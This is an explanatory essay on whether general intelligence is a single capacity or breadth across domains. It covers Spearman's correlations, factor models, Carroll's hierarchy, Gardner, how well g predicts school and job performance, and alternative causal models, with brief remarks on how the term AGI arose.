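# General Intelligence as One Capacity or as Breadth, and What Human Genius Shows

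## Two meanings of general intelligence

People say a mind has general intelligence when it does well in many different subjects. The phrase has two meanings, which people often confuse. It can mean good performance across many subjects, or one underlying ability that produces good performance wherever its owner applies it. Psychologists have argued over that ability since 1904, and around 2000 computer scientists adopted the phrase to name the kind of machine they wanted to build.

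Suppose one person is a world chess champion but average at everything else, including arithmetic, languages and judging other people. Another has never come first in anything but is good at everything, from algebra and French to carpentry and running a meeting. Which of them is the better example of general intelligence?

The second person is the natural choice, and that choice is correct by definition if "general intelligence" means performing well across a wide range of tasks. If it means one underlying ability, nobody can answer yet, because the description covers only how well each person performs, not why.

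A domain is a subject or kind of task with its own knowledge and methods, such as chess, algebra or French. Depth is how well a mind performs in one domain. Breadth is the number and variety of domains in which a mind performs well, whatever the cause. The champion has great depth and little breadth, and the all-rounder has breadth and moderate depth. A single capacity is one underlying ability that causes good performance in many domains. Researchers can observe breadth by testing a person in enough domains, but they have to infer a single capacity from performance that usually has other possible explanations.

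### Breadth without a single capacity, and the reverse

An all-rounder, someone who is good at many things, may have no single capacity that explains it. Suppose that skills in algebra, French, carpentry and so on were entirely independent, so that a person's standing in one didn't predict their standing in another. Half of all people would be above average in the first skill, half of those would also be above average in the second, and so on. With ten such skills, one person in 1,024 would be above average in all ten. A city of a million would have nearly a thousand such people, and all of them would look generally intelligent. Finding an all-rounder is therefore no evidence for a single capacity. Finding more all-rounders than you would expect from independent skills would be evidence, but good schooling, for example, could also produce that result by improving many separate skills at once.

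The chess champion may have a single general capacity and show none of it outside chess. Someone who learns everything quickly but has studied only one subject will perform well only in that subject. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who began the statistical study of talent, thought that gifted people were often like this. Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* reprints a passage in which Galton compares devotion to one pursuit with a young man's love for a brunette, which doesn't show that he could never have loved a blonde. As evidence, Galton said that men of genius who found themselves in unfamiliar situations coped with an insight that surprised even their close friends. This evidence is weak because Galton already admired these men and gives no count of the gifted men who coped badly.

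In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton names several Cambridge men who had come first in mathematics in their year and were also outstanding in classics. He reports that by his own day nobody came first in both, because preparing for the top places in mathematics had become so laborious that no one had time to do the same in a second subject. The best recent double result he could find was fourth place in mathematics and seventh in classics. On Galton's account, breadth at the very top shrank because each subject took more time, not because of any change in natural ability, which had presumably not declined in two generations. The comparison is rough, since Cambridge set up its classical honours examination only in 1824 and the evidence for the earlier cases comes from prizes and later careers.

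To tell whether a chess champion has unused capacity or a gift for chess alone, an examiner would have to give him something new to learn and see how well he does. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, and distinguish it from achievement and expertise on familiar tasks. By that definition, a chess title won after years of play is rather weak evidence for or against high intelligence.

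Pearson writes beside the Galton passage that great science needs both analytical power and imagination, and that the two do not seem to be correlated. Many brilliant algebraists, he says, lack the imagination to find problems worth solving. If he was right, even depth in a single domain can depend on two largely unrelated abilities.

### Correlation and variance

Much of the evidence about human intelligence depends on correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, and high scores in one go with high scores in the other. At 0, a straight-line prediction from one to the other is useless. At −1, the prediction is again perfect, but high scores in one go with low scores in the other.

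The classic example comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), who collected examination results from a preparatory school for boys. He worked from each boy's place in the class order, adjusted for age. Among 22 boys, places in French and places in English correlated at r = 0.67. ("English" here meant all the lessons that the school taught in English, including history, geography and scripture.)

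The calculation goes like this. For each boy, take x, the distance of his English result from the middle of the group, and y, the distance of his French result from the middle. Multiply the two. A boy who is above the middle in both subjects, or below it in both, gives a positive product, while a boy who is above in one and below in the other gives a negative product. Add up the products for all the boys, then divide by a quantity that keeps the answer between −1 and 1:

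r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where Σ means "the sum over all the boys".

Variance measures how widely scores spread, and is calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. The share of the variance in the boys' French results that can be predicted from their English results is the square of the correlation. Here 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449, so English results account for about 45% of the variance in French results, and a straight-line prediction leaves the other 55% unexplained. People often misread a correlation of 0.67 as 67% of the variance, but that would take a correlation of about 0.82. Spearman avoided this mistake when he found a correlation of 0.86 between what two Latin exercises had in common and what two French exercises had in common. He squared it and reported an overlap of 74%.

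People who have an ability don't always use it widely. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of about 0.45 between people's overall intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. Squaring that gives a shared variance of about 20%, so many able people could still use their ability on one thing or on very little.

With a correlation of 0.67, if results follow a bell curve, about 73 of every 100 boys who are above average in English will also be above average in French, compared with 50 if the subjects were unrelated. At the same school, Spearman found that musical talent correlated positively with every subject, yet the best musician was, in his words, "far from standing high intellectually". He pointed out that a correlation is a tendency and that exceptions are part of it. Likewise, a chess champion whose other abilities are ordinary does not refute a positive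 correlation between chess and other skills.

Spearman's correlation of 0.67 is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement, because it comes from only 22 boys. With so few, a standard modern calculation gives a plausible range for the true correlation of roughly 0.35 to 0.85, or 12% to 72% of the variance. Spearman put his own margin of error for the school subjects at about 0.01, which was far too small.

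A larger sample would not reveal the cause either. Spearman gave two examples of correlation. The fortunes of two men will rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same company, because they have one definite thing in common. The weather was also supposed to correlate with sunspots, but that link would come from a complicated interaction of forces, not from something the two share. Results in French and English could be correlated for either kind of reason.

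### Three comparisons

Spearman compared boys with other boys. Other claims about general intelligence rest on comparing humans with other species, or a machine with a list of tasks. Writers switch between these comparisons, but evidence from one does not carry over to the others.

When psychologists compare people, they want to know why some do better than others across many subjects. Their correlations depend on differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in them, however important it was.

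A comparison of humans with chimpanzees concerns abilities that nearly all humans share. Almost any healthy child can learn a language, arithmetic and the rules of chess, and no chimpanzee comes close to learning all three. If a school's pupils were identical copies of one clever boy, with identical lessons and results, every x and y in Spearman's formula would be zero, and there would be no correlation to calculate. Each copy could still learn French, algebra and chess. So the lack of a general factor among people would not show that humans lack a general capacity to learn. Nor would the presence of a general factor show that they have one. Some pupils might be quicker than others in every subject because of health, sleep or a small difference in the speed of nerve signals, and this might have no bearing on why humans can learn algebra.

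Researchers usually test a machine by setting it a range of tasks and seeing how many it can do and how well. This needs only one machine, and it measures breadth. A person who passes the bar exam can probably also draft a letter, follow an argument and pick up a new area of law, because those abilities tend to go together in people, but we can't assume that they do in a machine. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this point about standardized human tests, which she says fail to distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that can learn flexibly. Researchers can also compare many AI systems with one another, as Spearman compared boys, and look for correlations among their scores. Gignac and Szodorai describe artificial general intelligence in that way, as a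 reflection of the variance that AI systems' performances share. This is also a study of differences, but among machines, and it needs its own data.

A chess champion can seem narrow compared with someone who is good at many things, but very broad compared with a chimpanzee, since he can talk, read, cook, handle money and find his way around foreign cities.

### Where the terms come from

The oldest of the modern terms is "genius", which Galton made a subject for statistics. In *Hereditary Genius*, he set out to show that natural ability runs in families, and he treated high reputation as "a pretty accurate test of high ability". That was a large assumption, given how much a reputation owes to birth and opportunity. In the preface to the 1892 edition, Galton explained that he had meant nothing more technical by "genius" than exceptionally high, inborn ability, and that he would now call the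 book *Hereditary Ability*. Today the word more often means achievement at or near the top of a field's history, which requires a good deal besides high ability.

The book also ranked human races by ability and proposed breeding "a highly-gifted race of men by judicious marriages". According to the website Theories of Race, it laid the conceptual foundation for Galton's eugenics, and his influence moved "intelligence" to the centre of psychology and educational policy.

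Spearman put "General Intelligence" in quotation marks in the title of his 1904 paper. He called the term provisional and left the psychological nature of what it described for later work. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which leaves open whether general intelligence is a single capacity. He leaned further towards one cause when he explained the general factor, or g, the statistical quantity that summarises what a set of positively correlated tests share. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had difficulty defining what g measured but believed that it tapped into a "mental energy".

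The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has a separate history. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. It had more depth in chess than almost any human but no breadth, and could not have played even draughts. Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought such projects had narrowed their field and who wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" used to dismiss everyone else's work as frivolous, although much of that narrow work, including game-playing, later helped advance the field.

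These researchers objected to a lack of breadth. Their objection left open whether the remedy was one powerful learning ability or a large collection of skills, and definitions of AGI still differ on this. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the phrase "general intelligence" for both humans and machines. She told the magazine that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities work against each other. Young children's rapidly changing minds, for example, help them learn fast and flexibly but make them poor long-term planners. If she is right, that is strong evidence against a single capacity that serves every purpose. It is much weaker evidence against breadth, because a mind with many abilities, some of them in tension, can still do well in a great many subjects.

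## How a general factor is found in test scores

To look for a general factor, psychologists give a large group of people a varied set of tests, called a battery, and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Ten tests make 45 pairs. Researchers reverse the sign of any score that counts errors or seconds, so that on every test a higher score means better performance.

Spearman's full table for the preparatory school covered classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive. They ran from 0.83, between classics and French, down to 0.40, between musical talent and telling tones apart. (Oddly, the boys' musical talent went more closely with their classics, at 0.63, than with their ear for pitch.)

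Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some pairs of subjects might well have correlated negatively, since studying French verbs leaves less time for algebra. In *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, Stern (2017) reports that numerous studies throughout the world have since confirmed Spearman's result.

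### The one-factor model

The simplest account of such a table is that every test measures one thing that all the tests share, plus something of its own:

score on test i = (loading of test i × g) + specific part

Here g is the general factor, and both g and the scores are in standard units, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. The specific part covers any skill that only this test needs, along with the luck of the day. The model assumes that the specific parts have nothing to do with g or with one another. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and the size of their correlation follows directly:

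r(i, j) = loading i × loading j

Suppose four tests have these loadings: vocabulary 0.8, computation 0.7, a block puzzle 0.6, and digit span (repeating a string of digits from memory) 0.5. Vocabulary and computation should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The whole table looks like this:

| | Vocabulary | Computation | Block puzzle | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
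| Computation | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block puzzle | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

Someone one standard deviation above the mean on g is ahead of about 84% of people. On average, that person would score 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary but only 0.5 above it in digit span.

Researchers work in the other direction, because they can see the correlations but not the loadings. To find vocabulary's loading, they multiply its correlation with computation by its correlation with the block puzzle, then divide by the correlation between those two tests: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The other two loadings cancel, which leaves the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is 0.8. In real data each trio of tests gives a slightly different answer, so a computer program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table.

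Three tests can't show whether the model is right. They have three correlations and three loadings, and some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. With four tests there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail. Four tests split into two pairs in three different ways, and if one factor explains everything, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs must give the same answer each time:

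0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

If a single general factor explains the correlations among four tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test is related to the factor. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. According to the tetrad rule, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same result for every split, because each product contains all four loadings once. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, that result is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168.

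In 1904 Spearman tested his idea of one common function with a looser version of the rule, which he called a hierarchy. Whichever subject he compared the others with, they came out in nearly the same order, with classics at the top. His four school subjects also come close to the exact rule, with products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. Gaps of that size mean little in a sample of 22 boys.

He allowed for an exception when subjects closely resemble each other, as his pairs of Latin and French exercises did. In the four-test example, suppose fast reading improves scores on both vocabulary and computation, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product is now 0.21 while the other two are still 0.168, so the rule fails and one factor no longer explains the table, even though all six correlations are still positive. A positive manifold is therefore much weaker evidence for a single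 factor than a good fit to a one-factor model.

### How much of the variance the factor covers

The square of a test's loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. In the example the squares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, and their average is 0.435. So the general factor accounts for 43.5% of the variance in the four tests, and the specific parts account for the other 56.5%.

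Many studies report the first principal component instead. This is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, and people often use it as a stand-in for the general factor. In the example, it captures about 57% of the variance.

The two figures differ because the factor contains only what the tests share, whereas the component is a sum of whole scores, including the parts specific to each test. Each test's correlation with the component is therefore partly a correlation with itself. Digit span, for example, has a loading of 0.5 on the factor but correlates at 0.65 with the component. If four tests had nothing in common, a general factor would account for none of the variance, but the first component would still capture 25%, since it could be one of the four tests. The gap shrinks as tests are added. With forty tests, ten at each of the loadings in the example, the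 component would capture about 45%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the share of the variance that the first component usually explains in human test batteries. Both figures from the example fall in that range, so a claim that "g explains half the variance" is hard to interpret unless the writer says which quantity they mean and how many tests went into it. Every table of correlations has a first component, so finding one is not in itself a discovery.

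### Thurstone's separate abilities and Carroll's three levels

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, made the most serious early challenge to Spearman. In 1938 he published results from 56 tests he had given to 240 people, mostly students. He described several primary abilities rather than one general factor. They included verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

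Thurstone's result depended partly on his method. When a table of correlations needs several factors, many different sets of factors reproduce the correlations equally well, much as a map stays accurate when someone rotates its grid lines. Thurstone chose the position in which each test had high loadings on one or two factors and loadings near zero on the rest. This made the factors easy to name, but it also spread the general factor across them. Because he kept the grid lines at right angles, his abilities were uncorrelated by construction. His sample also mattered. He tested university students, whose range of ability had already been narrowed by selection, and correlations between test scores shrink when people differ less in ability.

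Thurstone then relaxed the requirement that factors be uncorrelated. In work on schoolchildren that he and Thelma Gwinn Thurstone published in 1941, the factors correlated positively with one another. He could now treat the primary abilities as if they were tests and fit a general factor to their correlations. This restored the general factor, one level above the primary abilities.

This arrangement also explains the cases where the tetrad rule fails. Suppose the block puzzle has a loading of 0.75 on spatial ability, and spatial ability has a loading of 0.8 on g. The puzzle's loading on g is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, as in the example. A second puzzle just like it would also have a loading of 0.6 on g, so g alone would predict a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between the two. Their actual correlation would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, because they share spatial ability as well as g.

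By the 1990s psychologists had hundreds of such studies, which used different tests and methods of analysis. John Carroll, an American psychologist, reanalysed more than 460 data sets with a common procedure and published the results in 1993. He found three levels: dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about eight broad abilities in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Raymond Cattell had described two of the broad abilities in earlier work. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is the knowledge a person has acquired from schooling and culture.

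Later researchers merged Carroll's scheme with that of Cattell and his student John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many modern test batteries follow. Geary (2025) says in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* that psychologists now accept this kind of hierarchy but still argue about its top level. He gives arithmetic and geometry as examples of narrow abilities within a broad mathematical one.

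Horn never accepted the general factor. He regarded it as a hodgepodge that depended on which tests a researcher included. Carroll conceded part of this, saying that the tests "flavored" the general factor in any one data set. A battery made up mostly of memory tests, for example, should produce a factor that leans towards memory. Researchers can check Horn's objection, because it predicts that different batteries will produce different general factors.

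### Whether different batteries find the same factor

*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier study by Robert Thorndike. He assembled six batteries of eight tests each from tests for military recruits, then inserted 17 further tests into each battery in turn. The inserted tests' loadings on the general factor correlated between batteries at 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. A test's loading therefore depends mostly on the test itself and partly on the other tests in the battery.

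Johnson and colleagues compared the general factors from three test batteries whose designers had different ideas of what mental ability consists of. They had scores from 436 adults on 42 tests from these batteries, no two of which were the same. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, is fairly balanced. The researchers fitted a separate hierarchy of factors to each battery, with a general factor at the top, and then correlated the three general factors. The correlations were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

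Johnson and Bouchard (2005) point out that this is the opposite of what Horn and others had expected. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reported the same finding with five test batteries.

These near-perfect correlations are between factors estimated after removing measurement error and everything specific to each test. People's actual scores on two batteries would correlate less strongly. The sample was also unusual. It came from a study of twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses, and its average IQ was 118.5 on 1955 norms, compared with a population mean of 100.

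The result is also less surprising than it looks. In 1938, Samuel Wilks proved that two weighted sums of the same variables will correlate at close to 1 if there are many variables, they all correlate positively and all the weights are positive. Johnson and colleagues raise this objection to studies that had extracted g from one set of tests by several methods and found almost perfect agreement. The theorem does not strictly apply to their own study, because the three batteries had no tests in common, but any broad average of positively correlated tests will still resemble any other. The result shows that one varied battery measures the same general factor as another, but it does not show what causes that factor.

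The study's loadings for real tests are close to those in the four-test example: 0.81 or 0.82 for three vocabulary tests, 0.75 for numerical ability, 0.62 for a block puzzle and 0.52 for digit span. The highest was 0.85, for a test about relationships in a family tree, and the lowest was 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing figure in a pattern, is reputed to be the purest measure of g. Its loading was only 0.67, although the researchers used a modified version without a time limit.

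*More than just 1 g* cites a study of two widely used test batteries. In both, fluid reasoning was the broad ability closest to g, but the individual tests with the highest loadings were tests of knowledge. The paper treats this as a paradox, and it means we can't tell what g is from which test has the highest loading. Vocabulary's high loading, for example, doesn't show that g is mostly education, even though vocabulary looks like learned knowledge.

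Johnson and colleagues estimate that the general factor accounts for "perhaps half" of the variability in mental ability. They add that the rest is not just noise, because particular strengths in memory, number or the perception of shapes showed up from one battery of tests to the next. Two people with the same overall score can therefore have quite different strengths.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

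Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed in 1983 that people have several largely independent intelligences. He began with seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill with the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other features of nature.

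Gardner based the list on cases in which brain damage had destroyed one ability and spared others, on prodigies and savants with a single extraordinary gift, and on the different ages at which abilities mature. He did not derive it from correlations between test scores. His sources are good evidence that the brain has separable parts, but weak evidence about whether the abilities are independent across healthy people. A stroke can take away someone's speech and leave their sense of direction intact, even if people who speak well also tend to navigate well.

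Several of Gardner's intelligences overlap with what ordinary test batteries measure, and those intelligences are not independent of one another. In the data from Johnson and colleagues, vocabulary, computation and mental rotation of shapes all load substantially on the same general factor. In 2006, Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on a general factor. Loadings were lower for the other tests, especially those of bodily skill.

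Gardner has long objected that paper-and-pencil tests favour linguistic and logical skill whatever they are meant to measure, which would create a general factor artificially. This could explain some of the correlations, but it can't easily explain Spearman's figures on music, because the school ranked the boys' musical ability itself, and that ranking correlated at between 0.51 and 0.63 with every school subject. The figures are rough, but well above zero. Gardner's case looks strongest for bodily skill and for abilities that nobody yet knows how to test well.

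### What the factor predicts at school and at work

The general factor predicts school results quite well, so it is more than a curiosity of test batteries. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples with more than 105,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence test scores and school grades after statistical corrections. That correlation corresponds to about 29% of the variance in grades.

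Ian Deary and colleagues found a higher figure in 2007, in a study that followed more than 70,000 English children. A general factor from ability tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the children's national examinations at 16. A higher figure is expected when two factors are compared, because the errors and peculiarities of single examinations largely average out. Among individual subjects, the early factor accounted for the most variance in mathematics, about 59%, and the least in art and design, 18%.

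Job performance is harder to predict, and estimates have fallen sharply. For more than two decades the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced this figure to studies that the US Employment Service had run on its own test battery. The average observed correlation in those studies was 0.28, to which Hunter then made two corrections.

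One correction was for random error in the supervisors' ratings used to measure job performance. Such error weakens the ratings' correlation with anything else, so researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Hunter put the reliability at 0.60, which raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.36 (0.28 / √0.60). Sackett and colleagues accept this correction.

Sackett and colleagues reject the other correction, which is for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high scores, those hired differ less in ability than those who applied, and the correlation among them shrinks, as it would among Thurstone's students. To compensate, Hunter increased the figure by a further 42%, from 0.36 to 0.51. But most of the studies had tested people who were already in their jobs and had not been hired using the test. The range of their scores would be restricted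 only to the extent that the actual hiring method, such as an interview, favoured people who would also score high on the test. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a correction as large as Hunter's would require the hiring method to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlation they could find between ability tests and other hiring methods was about 0.50. Unless the employer was extremely selective, a correlation of that size would justify a correction of less than 10%.

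Their own estimate for cognitive ability is 0.31. Estimates for most other ways of choosing staff fell too, though not equally:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Estimate by Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for all) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Scored life-history questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Sample of the work itself | 0.54 | 0.33 |
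| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The new ranking conflicts with the still common claim, made by Geary for example, that fluid abilities and the mental processes that support them are the best predictors of both academic learning and work performance. This may well be true of academic learning, but structured interviews now appear to predict work performance better.

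Some researchers have criticized the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the argument for omitting the range correction in studies of existing employees. When Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented the new estimates to people who design hiring systems, in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, other critics said it was premature to demote ability tests because the new average doesn't account for job complexity, and ability probably matters more in complex work.

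Job complexity explains little of the fall, though the complaint about it is fair. Hunter's 0.51 came from jobs of medium complexity. Removing the range correction alone lowers it to 0.36. Including the early studies of all the other jobs lowers it to 0.32, and adding later studies and other reviews gives 0.31. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about the range correction, and Sackett and colleagues have the better argument on that, at least for studies in which the employer never used the test. Even a correction of 10% would raise their estimate only to about 0.34.

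Those figures come from studies done in the last century. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67 of every 100 workers with above-average test scores will also be above average at their jobs. The number is 60 at a correlation of 0.31 and 57 at 0.22, compared with 50 if the test predicted nothing.

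## What could cause the general factor

The general factor would predict grades just as well if it were only a summary of good performance and not a cause of it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Daily readings from several thermometers in a room correlate because the temperature causes all of them. The figures used to calculate an economic index, such as employment and retail sales, may also correlate, but the index doesn't cause them.

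Factor analysis would find a strong general factor in both sets of figures. Krakauer uses "psychometric g" for the statistical regularity and "psychological g" for a single capacity that explains it. Few psychologists doubt psychometric g, but only the oldest of the four main explanations for the positive manifold requires psychological g.

### One cause behind every test

Spearman suggested that the cause was mental energy, but he never found a way to measure it. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist and prominent defender of g, favoured the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. Others have proposed working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while working with it.

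If one of these were the whole cause, a good measure of it should correlate with g at close to 1 after correcting for measurement error. Very simple mental tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, usually correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, which is under 9% of the variance. In 2001, however, Ian Deary and colleagues timed 900 Scots in their fifties as they chose between four buttons, and found a correlation of 0.49 between quick responses and intelligence scores, which still leaves three-quarters of the variance unexplained. Douglas Detterman reviewed the simplest tasks in 2000 and concluded that each correlates with g but not with the others, which is odd if they all measure the same speed. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found that brain size correlates with IQ at 0.24.

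Working memory is a stronger candidate. In a typical test, people read sentences aloud while trying to remember the last word of each one. Two reviews from 2005 estimated the correlation between working memory and fluid reasoning at 0.72 and 0.85. A third review from the same year estimated the correlation between working memory and g at only 0.48, which means they share 23% of their variance. Working memory also seems to have several parts, including updating what is held in mind and ignoring distractions, so it may not be a single cause.

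In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues point out that no proposed cause of g has won general acceptance. They add that Jensen was perhaps inconsistent, since he sometimes argued that g might not correspond to any single process.

### Many small elements

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) report in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* that Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, realised as early as 1914 that Spearman's data did not require a general ability. He imagined that the mind has a great many small elements, which he called bonds. Each person has some strong bonds and some weak ones, and the strength of one is unrelated to the strength of another. Every test draws on a random share of the bonds, and the score is the sum of their strengths.

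Suppose there are 1,000 bonds. Vocabulary draws on 64% of them and computation on 49%. If both draws are random, we should expect 49% of vocabulary's 640 bonds to be in the computation test as well, which is about 314. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the two totals multiplied together:

314 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56

For any two tests with shares p_i and p_j, this simplifies to:

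expected r(i, j) = √(p_i × p_j)

If the block puzzle has a share of 36% and digit span a share of 25%, their correlation should be √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30. The other four pairs give 0.48, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.35. These are exactly the correlations that a single general factor produced in the four-test example, so the tetrad rule holds here too and can't distinguish the two models. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fitted Thomson's model to test scores and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

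However, a loading means different things in the two models. In Spearman's, a loading of 0.8 for vocabulary means that vocabulary depends heavily on one ability. In Thomson's, it means that vocabulary uses 64% of the mind, because the loading is the square root of the fraction used.

Critics have questioned whether Thomson got rid of g. If we add up the strength of all 1,000 of a person's bonds, the total's correlation with each test exactly equals that test's loading. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that the bonds model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson himself disclaimed it as a description of how the mind physically works. Tredoux is partly right. Thomson's model does contain a quantity that behaves like g, but it is a total and not an ability, so two people could have the same total with almost no strong bonds in common.

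Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another defender of g, raised three further objections, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list. Some narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Some tests that look alike, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. And brain damage can destroy one skill while sparing the rest. The first objection is weak, because a test that looks narrow may not be. People learn what words mean through years of listening, remembering and guessing from context, and a vocabulary test reflects all of that. The third is a good objection to purely random sampling, but it does not rule out a version in which some bonds serve many tests and others serve only one.

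### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues borrowed their explanation from ecology, where species that benefit each other can flourish together. They suggest that abilities do the same during childhood. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, for example, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, and describe it with an equation for how fast each ability grows:

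dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, and dx_i/dt is how fast it is changing. The number a_i sets how quickly the ability tends to grow, and K_i is the ceiling it would reach without help from other abilities, because of limits such as the size of the brain systems involved. The first half of the equation describes growth without that help, which speeds up at first and then slows to zero as x_i approaches K_i. The second half adds the help. M_ij is how strongly ability j helps ability i, and Σ_j sums the help from all the other abilities.

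Growth stops when the two halves cancel out, which happens when:

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

So each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus a fraction of every other ability. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the ceilings at random, so a high ceiling for one ability didn't predict a high ceiling for another, and set the strength of every link, M, to 0.05. The final abilities still correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. When they made the links stronger within four groups of abilities (0.08) than between the groups (0.02), they got four group factors with a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

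People in this simulation differ in general ability because some happen to have higher limits, on average, on their separate abilities, and growth in one ability helps the others grow. One person may have a high overall score because of an excellent memory, and another because of a gift for language.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues say that the interactions can be weak, and can even include some negative ones. Each link in the simulation is indeed weak. But every ability receives help from 15 others, and 15 × 0.05 is 0.75, so in total the help is considerable. Solving the equation for other values of M shows how much depends on it:

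| Strength of each link (M) | Final level of ability (1 = no help) | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.87 |

If the links are stronger than about 0.067, the abilities grow without limit. For the links to produce realistic correlations, their strength must therefore fall within a fairly narrow range, and most of what an adult can do must come from abilities strengthening one another. Researchers can test this strong claim about development by following children over time.

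### A few processes that limit many tasks

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It resembles Thomson's model, but the overlap between tests isn't random. Nearly every hard test item draws on a few executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and suppressing an obvious wrong answer, as well as on skills specific to words, numbers or shapes.

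On this theory, executive processes act as a bottleneck. Someone's chance of solving an item is their chance of coping with its executive demands multiplied by their chance of coping with its other demands. If someone has a 95% chance of managing the words in a verbal puzzle but a 50% chance of keeping track of the rules, they will solve it about 48% of the time. Perfect verbal skill would raise that only to 50%. Someone with a 70% chance of managing the words and a 90% chance of keeping track of the rules will solve it 63% of the time. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but verbal skill can't make up for losing track of the rules.

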